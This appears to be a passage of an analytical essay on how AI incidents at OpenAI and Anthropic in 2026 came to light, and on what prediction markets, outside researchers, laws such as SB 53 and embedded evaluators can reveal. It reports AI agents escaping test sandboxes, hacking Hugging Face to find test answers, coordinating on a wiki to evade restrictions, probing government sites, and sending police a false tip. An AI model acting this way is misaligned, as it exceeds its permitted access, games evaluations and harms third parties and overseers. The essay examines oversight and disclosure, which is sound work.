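| Failed attempt on a US Department of Education site | June 17 | Transluce, in September | 100 days; OpenAI had not confirmed it | Former officials gave general warnings in August |
| Access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | OpenAI, in mid-August | 97 days | Transluce reported a related attempt on the day of the announcement |
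| Unrequested actions involving US Census Bureau and SEC data | Summer | OpenAI, apparently long afterwards | Uncertain; public on September 25 | As for the Department of Education |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | July 11 | Hugging Face | 10 days | Hugging Face had announced a breach on July 16 |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July 18 | Anthropic | 83 days | The police had marked the tip as spam |
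| OpenAI's model gets out of a restricted training environment | September 20 | OpenAI's monitoring, within 15 minutes | About 5 days | General calls to slow AI development |

It is unclear whether any prediction market listed a question about these incidents before they became public. In June, few people would have thought to ask whether AI agents were leaving each other notes on a nearly abandoned German wiki.

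### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack has the most detailed chronology, which appears in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The tests ran in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to their tests.

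Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert flagged strange activity on OpenAI's internal network, but OpenAI did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files OpenAI's agents had used, and OpenAI realised that the agents were probably the attackers. It told the public on July 21.

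Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and its announcement and records helped OpenAI work out what had happened. Its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have identified the source on their own. Someone who only followed the news could have learned about the attack on July 16, but would have had little reason to suspect that it came from an AI developer's own test.

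OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice. Around May 26 an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline, but cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, four days before the intrusion began.

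OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had the useful evidence more than six weeks before the attack, but people with authorised access underestimated it. Outsiders could not have seen the alerts, because that part of the agents' activity was on OpenAI's own systems, and they might have done no better if they had.

### When OpenAI first paused training

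News organisations disagree about when OpenAI first paused training. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) described September's pause as the second in three months and placed the first in July. Axios reported an earlier pause on August 18.

The two were probably describing different decisions. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and of models derived from it. In August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Another decision may have added to the confusion. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing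 a model's internal deployment, meaning its use by employees and not its training, while the company built new safeguards.

September's pause was broader, covering the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, as well as running them with tools. By that count, it was the third training pause. Whether a bet that OpenAI would "pause training" by the end of July paid out could have depended on whether the rules counted a halt to a single family of models.

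Condon wrote that the September decision came hours after OpenAI's disclosures of Friday, September 25. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. If these dates are right, the company had paused some of its most important work about five days before the public heard, and outsiders had missed both the pause and the incident that caused it.

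### What the companies caught themselves

In the September 20 incident, a research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody stopped the run manually until about two and a half hours later.

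The chatbot's operator presumably had a record of the exchange, but one more user asking questions would hardly have stood out. Without OpenAI's monitoring, the public might never have heard about the exchange. OpenAI may have disclosed it quickly partly because, earlier that month, the company had introduced a framework for disclosing unexpected model behaviour, after independent researchers exposed two incidents it had kept quiet about.

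The Australian case shows how a lag builds up when detection is slow. An OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare statistics portal on June 18. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack, and emailed a public government inbox on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 23. Taking August 15 as the date of discovery gives

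58 days to detect + 26 days to notify + 13 days to announce = 97 days.

OpenAI said it had planned to give the agencies a detailed account after its investigation, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Faster notification could have shortened the delay by a few weeks, but most of the delay came before anyone at the company is known to have noticed the incident.

What OpenAI's agent did is still disputed. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to the data without requiring a login, so the agent may have followed the site's own directions. Albanese had said the agent found a way around repeated refusals, but neither the government nor OpenAI had released the activity logs that could settle the matter. An official announcement from the affected party is much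 better evidence than a rumour, but it can still be wrong about the nature of an incident.

The Philadelphia police had the evidence of Anthropic's false tip from the first day but didn't recognise it. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It told the police that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description of a perpetrator.

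The police received the message, marked it as spam and did not investigate it. Only Anthropic could easily connect it with a test, and the company took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says Anthropic took two months to report the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) includes detection in that period, which is fairer to Anthropic because the company could not report the incident before noticing it.

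Anthropic's report of October 9 also covered cases in which its models exploited flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. The company switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This decision was an admission that its monitoring had been inadequate, so the report may not list every case.

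### What researchers found in public records

The most successful outside investigators examined what the agents had left behind. According to Willison, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues began by asking whether there was evidence of other AI agents on the internet. Their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), describes about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers to timed research questions and advice on getting around their restrictions. People had edited the main wiki the agents used only 20 times in the previous decade.

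An administrator was already deleting OpenAI agents' pages from a German wiki in June, but the wider public did not learn of the activity until late August. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as undetected until then. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI arrived on June 21, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. Von Arx and her co-authors inferred that OpenAI had found the message board and intervened.

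This is a good inference, though the visits alone don't establish what anyone at OpenAI understood. If the company did learn of the activity on June 21, it noticed 28 days after the first post, and the public found out 75 days later. The main problem on the wiki would then have been that people who knew said nothing. In the Australian case, most of the delay came before discovery, so better monitoring would have helped more there.

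OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, noted that the company's statement did not include the date it learned of the activity. OpenAI described the incident as similar to ones it had already disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. The lack of a standard may explain why nobody published a formal report, but it is a weaker excuse for not telling the wiki's owner.

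A week later, three of the same four researchers, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026). RubyGems had known about the attack since May, when a member of its security team announced that hundreds of packages were involved and that new sign-ups had been suspended, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. The researchers linked the packages to OpenAI through names containing "oai" and similarities with the wiki agents, which OpenAI had by then acknowledged. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the report, found the similarities the most convincing evidence, and they are stronger evidence than the names because anyone can put "oai" in a name.

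OpenAI replied that the tasks it had set were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). The researchers had largely agreed, describing the tasks as attempts to look up information on the web. But the agents' actions could still do harm, because the packages also included an attempt to steal users' credentials. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had worked.

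### Transluce and the government sites

Transluce used a similar method in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), published on September 23. The paper reported agent activity dating back to at least March 6 in the public records of a web-scanning service, and weaker evidence of activity from November 2025. The records included failed attempts to hack three public data providers, one of them an Australian government health site.

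The Department of Education finding came from a Portuguese web archive. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found more than 200,000 requests to a department site on June 17, including one crude and unsuccessful attempt to get past its normal limits. The requests matched a question about school counsellors and bullying in four states, taken from a public test of web research. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning "oai". Transluce told the department on September 25, and the press reported the story the same day.

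OpenAI had not confirmed the incident when the Associated Press reported it on September 26, and the department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its site or databases. That is compatible with Transluce's finding, because a failed attempt would leave the databases unharmed. The attempt probably came from OpenAI, given the tags and the resemblance to earlier activity, but Transluce didn't confidently attribute a similar attempt on Library and Archives Canada to anyone.

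Some press accounts confused the government incidents with one another. Condon's Associated Press report placed agents' use of developer keys in the Education Department case, probably by mistake. TechSpot placed it at the Census Bureau, and the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, also lists the Census and Education incidents separately. In the SEC case, agents took information that was already public and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. According to Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026), the New York Times reported that OpenAI learned of its agents' conduct on the federal sites only much later.

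DiMolfetta noted that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems. This was reasonable to expect after the Hugging Face attack, but such an intrusion had already happened in June. The officials had inferred the general risk from public news, whereas Transluce's records could be used to identify a site and a date.

Public records have gaps, too. Another security company, Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours checking the evidence. Its report, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues' *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), found that agents had entered some staging environments, which developers use for testing. The company couldn't rule out access to sensitive data because some records had been erased or were inaccessible. Transluce had seen no successful break-in in its own material, but had also warned that the material was incomplete.

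### Evaluators who depend on the company's permission

Independent evaluators can see much more when a developer gives them access. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, giving the researchers a few days on site and limiting the review to roughly the week of the breach. The review did not cover a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week.

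The final reports of August 26 did not explicitly mention the wiki, although OpenAI-linked visitors had been on it two months earlier. The wiki seems to have involved a separate group of agents and fell outside the period under review, so the omission doesn't suggest that the evaluators were careless. But when the terms of a review are narrow, people with direct evidence of one incident can remain unaware of another. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such evaluators also have to stay on good terms with the company to keep their access.

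Evaluators who run their own tests depend less on what a developer chooses to show them. OpenAI later reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol during the institute's own cybersecurity tests. The institute also found that its set-up may have been a cause, because nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. The institute could examine both the model's failings and the test's, which a trader reading about the incident would have had trouble telling apart.

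### What staff said, and what it cost them

In the wiki case, unnamed OpenAI staff told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but as Nolan reports the two statements, that doesn't quite address the complaint, which was about executives. The staff accounts support the researchers' inference that OpenAI knew before the report came out. But "for weeks" could mean only since August, so the visitor records are still the main evidence that it knew as early as June.

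Others resigned publicly. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, Digital Market Reports wrote.

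Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because he had led the work of explaining the company's safety to the public. But a judgement on a culture, like the directors' complaint about Altman's candour in 2023, may be well founded and still give outsiders nothing specific to check. Both resignations came after the public had heard about the Hugging Face attack, so they serve less as early warnings than as evidence of how seriously two insiders took the situation. As with the departures of 2024, counting only the people who spoke up would miss those who left quietly or stayed.

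In October, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers after asking for their messages. A company might do this to people who leaked trade secrets or to people who exposed a safety failure. Either way, colleagues thinking of talking to a reporter would have a new reason not to.

### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

The known incidents are a biased sample of what happened. Seven of the eight in the table involve OpenAI, which could mean that its controls were worse or that it ran more agents. But its agents also left "oai" in tags, package names and account names, which made them unusually easy to find. Researchers who then searched for similar cases would naturally find more from OpenAI. An expert named Torr told Scientific American that some other companies may not have been as forthcoming. TechSpot notes that Anthropic has separately admitted that its agents escaped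 a test environment and hacked three organisations.

After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and it could in principle be applied here. Suppose a company's own review finds 10 incidents, outsiders find 6, and 3 are on both lists. The company has found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it is equally good at finding all the others, it has found half of the total, which is therefore about

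10 × 6 / 3 = 20.

In this illustration, the two lists together contain 13 incidents, so about 7 would be missing from both. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that each could find any incident, but neither assumption holds for AI developers. Everyone is more likely to notice when an agent damages a public website, so the lists overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, and the estimate is too low. Outsiders can't find a failure that stays on the company's own network.

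The lags have a similar bias, because the incidents that take longest to surface are still missing from the data. Among the seven incidents with a known starting date, the median lag is 97 days. An incident that began after August 30 and took that long to surface would still have been secret on December 5.

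## What can outside signals be relied on for, and what must come from inside?

In 2026, independent researchers exposed three incidents without asking any developer's permission. Prediction markets and commentators don't need permission either, and they are faster and cheaper. On the Monday of the board crisis, Polymarket's traders had the same conflicting reports as CNN but judged Altman's chances more accurately. Anyone could look up the market price for free, and OpenAI could not withdraw it.

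Elections provide the best evidence on whether prediction market prices deserve trust, because they produce many results to check. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared prices from the 2024 US elections with statistical models built on polls. In the national presidential race, every market-based forecast was more accurate than every poll-based model. Kalshi was also more accurate than all the models in the state and Senate races, but not in individual House districts, where its contracts were listed for only six days and few people traded them. Contracts about trouble at an AI company usually resemble those House contracts more than the presidential ones.

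Heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle. Kalshi's prices favored the correct outcome in 78% of its markets and Polymarket's in 67%, while PredictIt, a much smaller exchange, did better than both. This measure is crude because it treats a price of 51% the same as one of 99%. Even when prices are perfectly calibrated, outcomes priced at 60% fail to happen four times in ten, so Polymarket's lower figure could partly reflect closer contests.

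*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trades. Prices in political markets tend to be too close to 50%, so candidates priced at 70% win more than 70% of the time. The paper warns that "raw prices should not be treated as context-free probabilities". There have been too few crises at AI companies to work out the right correction for them.

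### What traders can't add

Market prices mostly reflect information that is already public. In 2023 they usually moved after press reports, and in 2026 no trader is known to have spotted a safety incident first. Researchers who search public records find new facts, but only when an AI system has left traces outside the company.

A prediction market also depends on someone writing the question. Scott Alexander, in an early 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, estimated that Polymarket was settling about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand. But sports accounted for 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Alexander complained that the exchanges lacked questions central to important disagreements, such as whether AI will be misaligned, though it is hard to see how any exchange would settle that question.

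Even a well-written question is of little use if the facts never come out. For example, a contract on whether a developer suppressed a warning will resolve to "no" if the suppression succeeds.

### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose someone builds an alarm from outside signals, such as sharp price moves and bursts of resignations, and checks it weekly for one developer. Assume that a serious event happens in 0.4% of weeks, which is about the weekly risk of departure for a chief executive with a 20% chance of leaving within a year. Assume too that the alarm catches half of these events and also sounds in 5% of quiet weeks. These figures are invented, but they are not obviously unfair to the alarm. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, they give:

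| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious event | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Quiet week | about 50 | about 946 | 996 |

Only two of about 52 alarms are real. As a formula, the share is

(0.004 × 0.5) / (0.004 × 0.5 + 0.996 × 0.05) ≈ 3.9%.

The alarm raises the chance of a serious event nearly tenfold, from 0.4% to 3.9%. But quiet weeks are 249 times as common as serious ones, so a small error rate in quiet weeks produces most of the alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, it could sound in only 0.2% of quiet weeks, or about once a decade. Silence is even less informative, lowering the chance only from 0.4% to 0.2%.

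A second alarm helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. When two independent alarms of this quality sound in the same week, the chance of a serious event is about 29%, and with three it is about 80%. But outside signals are rarely independent. A falling price, a worried column and a viral post may all be reactions to the same news story, in which case the chance stays near 4%.

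The result also depends heavily on how often serious events happen. Seven known incidents involving OpenAI's agents or models began within about 19 weeks of 2026. If events that deserved an alarm happened in 10% of weeks, the same alarm would be right 53% of the time. People may disagree about whether to take outside warnings seriously because they disagree about how often things go wrong inside the company.

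What to do about a 4% alarm depends on the cost of responding. A response is worthwhile when

chance that the alarm is real × benefit of catching the event > cost of the response,

so at 3.9% the benefit has to be about 26 times the cost. Say that halting a training run costs $5 million. Doing so at every alarm would cost about $130 million for each real event caught. If an alarm instead led an auditor to spend $10,000 checking logs, the cost would be about $260,000 for each real event. An alarm would sound roughly every 19 weeks, so the auditor could check them all.

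False alarms are tolerable if investigating them takes little effort, but investigating alarms doesn't help with the half of events that come without one. It also requires someone who can see the logs. Asking the company may not be enough, since OpenAI reportedly refused to answer two members of Congress.

### False alarms and manipulation

False alarms can do damage before anyone checks them. Kalshi has partnerships with CNN, CNBC and Fox, according to the references in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026). Viewers who see "40% chance the chief executive is out this month" on television are unlikely to know that one buyer with a few thousand dollars produced the figure. Employees might start looking for other jobs and customers might delay contracts. *Price as Focal Point* warns that "a poorly calibrated market can still be socially influential".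 After enough false alarms, people would probably start ignoring the real ones.

Someone could raise a false alarm deliberately. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), earlier research had largely concluded that manipulation does not necessarily make prices less accurate. The usual reasoning is that anyone who pushes a price away from the truth gives other traders a chance to profit by pushing it back. They will do so only if they are watching and know enough to be confident.

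In a thin market, a false alarm is cheap. Under a common formula for automated market makers, the logarithmic market scoring rule, pushing a "yes" price from *p* up to *q* costs

*b* × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)),

where *b* is a sum that the market's sponsor chooses. With *b* at $1,000, moving the price from 5% to 50% costs about $640. If 5% was the right probability, the manipulator can expect to get about $150 back, so the false alarm costs about $500. A sponsor who sets *b* at $10,000 makes it ten times as expensive, but could lose about $30,000 if the event really happens. That is a small sum for a foundation that wants a reliable price, though few exchanges would spend it on a question that attracts little trading.

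Other manipulators interfere with the outcome or the evidence for it, rather than the price. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be settled using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before settlement, someone altered the map to show the town under Russian control. Polymarket paid out on "yes", the false advance disappeared from the map, and the institute dismissed a member of staff. In another case, Brian Armstrong ended a Coinbase earnings call by reading out words that people had bet he would say.

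*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* also found that manipulators took money from other Polymarket traders and made prices less informative in the ordinary market used to settle the contracts. Polymarket announced a change to its settlement method on July 30, 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported on manipulation of its cryptocurrency bets.

### Designing better questions

Exchanges could reduce several of these problems by listing the same questions about every large developer each quarter. One question might be whether any of the developer's AI agents got out of a restricted environment during that quarter. Traders could then bet before a crisis made the news, and after a few years there would be enough results for a crude test of calibration.

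A prediction contract's rules should separate the date of the event from the deadline for proving it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an escape in a given quarter, and a 30% chance that an escape would become public before the quarter ends. A contract that pays $1 only if an escape is public by then is worth 6 cents. If a named auditor with access to the company's records decides the outcome, and would find 90% of escapes, the contract is worth 18 cents, which is much closer to the 20% risk of an escape. Without an auditor, the deadline for proof should be at least a year or two away, because the median disclosure lag for the known 2026 incidents was 97 days.

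However, long deadlines distort low prices. If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar paid in two years is worth 1 / 1.04² ≈ 92.5 cents today. Even someone certain that no escape happened won't pay more than that for "no", so "yes" can stay at 7.5 cents even if nobody believes it. An exchange can largely fix this by paying interest on the money it holds.

It would also help to offer mutually exclusive answers, such as these four: no incident, an incident confined to the company's systems, one that reached outside systems, and one that caused serious harm. Their prices should total 100%, which makes errors easy to see, and traders wouldn't face the duplicate answers that spoiled Manifold's "why" market in 2023. An auditor can also place an incident in one of these categories much more easily than anyone can divide a board's motives into percentages.

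Auditors and the developer's staff should be barred from trading, and the auditor must be free to publish at least the category. For the most dangerous events, unpaid forecasts would be safer than bets.

### AI forecasters

AI forecasters could answer hundreds of these questions every day for very little money, and nobody would have to tie up cash or stand to gain from a failure. They are now good enough to take seriously. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. The choice of bots matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Four of the professionals still beat every bot individually.

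The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a different test, though the human forecasts in its comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that an AI anchored to market prices "will move when the market moves". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point is sound. An AI that copies Kalshi's price provides no independent warning. *Not So Fast* also said that Metaculus's professional forecasters led "by a large margin", which isn't true of the 2026 results.

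These comparisons used questions whose answers became public, mostly within months. They are weak evidence of how well an AI can estimate the chance of something a company is hiding. In that case, the AI would have the same news stories as everyone else. Many of the bots presumably also run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies they would be monitoring.

### What companies must report

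Better questions and forecasters still need facts from inside the companies. Five channels now provide some, or soon will.

| Channel | Speed | Who decides that an event counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports under California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The developer, at first | Narrow definition; the reports are confidential |
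| Incident reports under New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer, at first | No help until the developer notices |
| Independent audits in Illinois, from 2028 | Once a year | The auditor, within the audit's scope | An event may be months old before anyone looks |
| Whistleblowers | Any time | The employee, then officials or a court | Protection is patchy |
| Evaluators inside companies | Continuous access | The evaluator, subject to redactions | The company can withdraw access |

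SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most developed of the laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
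- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. "Catastrophic" refers to a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

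None of the known incidents of 2026 clearly qualifies. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage from the attack on Hugging Face. The fourth description might cover agents that escaped a restricted environment, but only if they deceived OpenAI and doing so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have made that judgement first. The law requires a report to include "the reasons the incident qualifies", but a developer that decides an incident doesn't qualify files nothing, so no official sees its reasoning.

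Members of the public, including groups such as Transluce, can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports, but it "may" review those from the public.

The deadline would have made only a modest difference in the Australian Medicare case, even if the incident had qualified. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on about day 84. A 15-day limit would have required a report to California officials by day 73, and New York's 72-hour limit would have required one by about day 61. Neither rule would have shortened the 58 days before OpenAI noticed the incident. The California report would also have been exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary that combines all the incidents, so readers won't learn which company had a problem.

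SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk may be more useful to outsiders, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A reporter who asks about such a risk can therefore give somewhat more weight to a clear denial, but the company can still decline to comment. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million, according to The Paypers. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company New York's law covers, since they all take in more than $500 million.

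Outsiders may not know which companies California's law covers. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies don't always publish how much computing they used. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify. The list is presumably longer now.

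Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can find incidents that the company missed or chose not to report. But if an incident happens at a random point in the year, the next audit will come six months later on average, and the auditor has to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without being able to tell whether the procedures work.

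### Employees who speak up

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Reporters are not among the protected recipients. If the employee sues and shows that the warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Contracts can't remove this protection, so an exit agreement like the ones OpenAI used until 2024 could not lawfully prevent such a warning.

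LawAI identifies several gaps in the law. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could mean much of the company or only a small safety team. It doesn't cover outside evaluation firms or contractors, although developers often hire contractors to test models. It is hard to estimate in advance whether a risk meets the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although a successful lawsuit could cost a company much more.

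Protection is broader when an employee reports a violation of the law, and a large developer violates SB 53 if it ignores its own published safety framework. This could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. If a developer's framework now requires a safety review and an executive skips it, any employee who has reasonable cause to believe this happened can report it to the state. A wider complaint about a chief executive's candour would still be a matter for the board.

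Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and show the reports to their directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director or officer it accuses. This gives employees a safer way to reach the board than the self-destructing emails of 2023, but the public would hear nothing unless someone took the matter further.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

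In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that people from outside organisations work inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have. These embedded evaluators are one of his five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing development. Anthropic had already started doing this voluntarily, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting this access.

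The terms address some of the usual objections. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, that the team had six researchers, with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

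Two METR publications from November show what access of this kind can add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of July 15, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only public documents could hardly have judged this with any confidence. But METR published the review 113 days after July 15, a longer delay than the median lag for the 2026 incidents.

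The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of its reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it described in October. It said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

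Cotra argues that while the science is this young, the evidence should be public along with the conclusions, so that other people can judge it. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. Both have a point, but when the evidence concerns a danger to the public, helping competitors is a weaker reason to withhold it than helping malicious actors.

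Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, arguing that METR is too small, that its staff are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before the terms came out, and METR's willingness to disagree about the warning threshold is some evidence that it can be at least a partial check. But Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority. Supporters compare embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners have legal authority.

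Another difficulty is that an evaluator that depends on a developer for a lot of business has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public.

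A law requiring embedded evaluators could stop a company from removing them after an unwelcome report. Legislators would still have to decide who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether an evaluator who finds an incident can declare it reportable when the developer disagrees.
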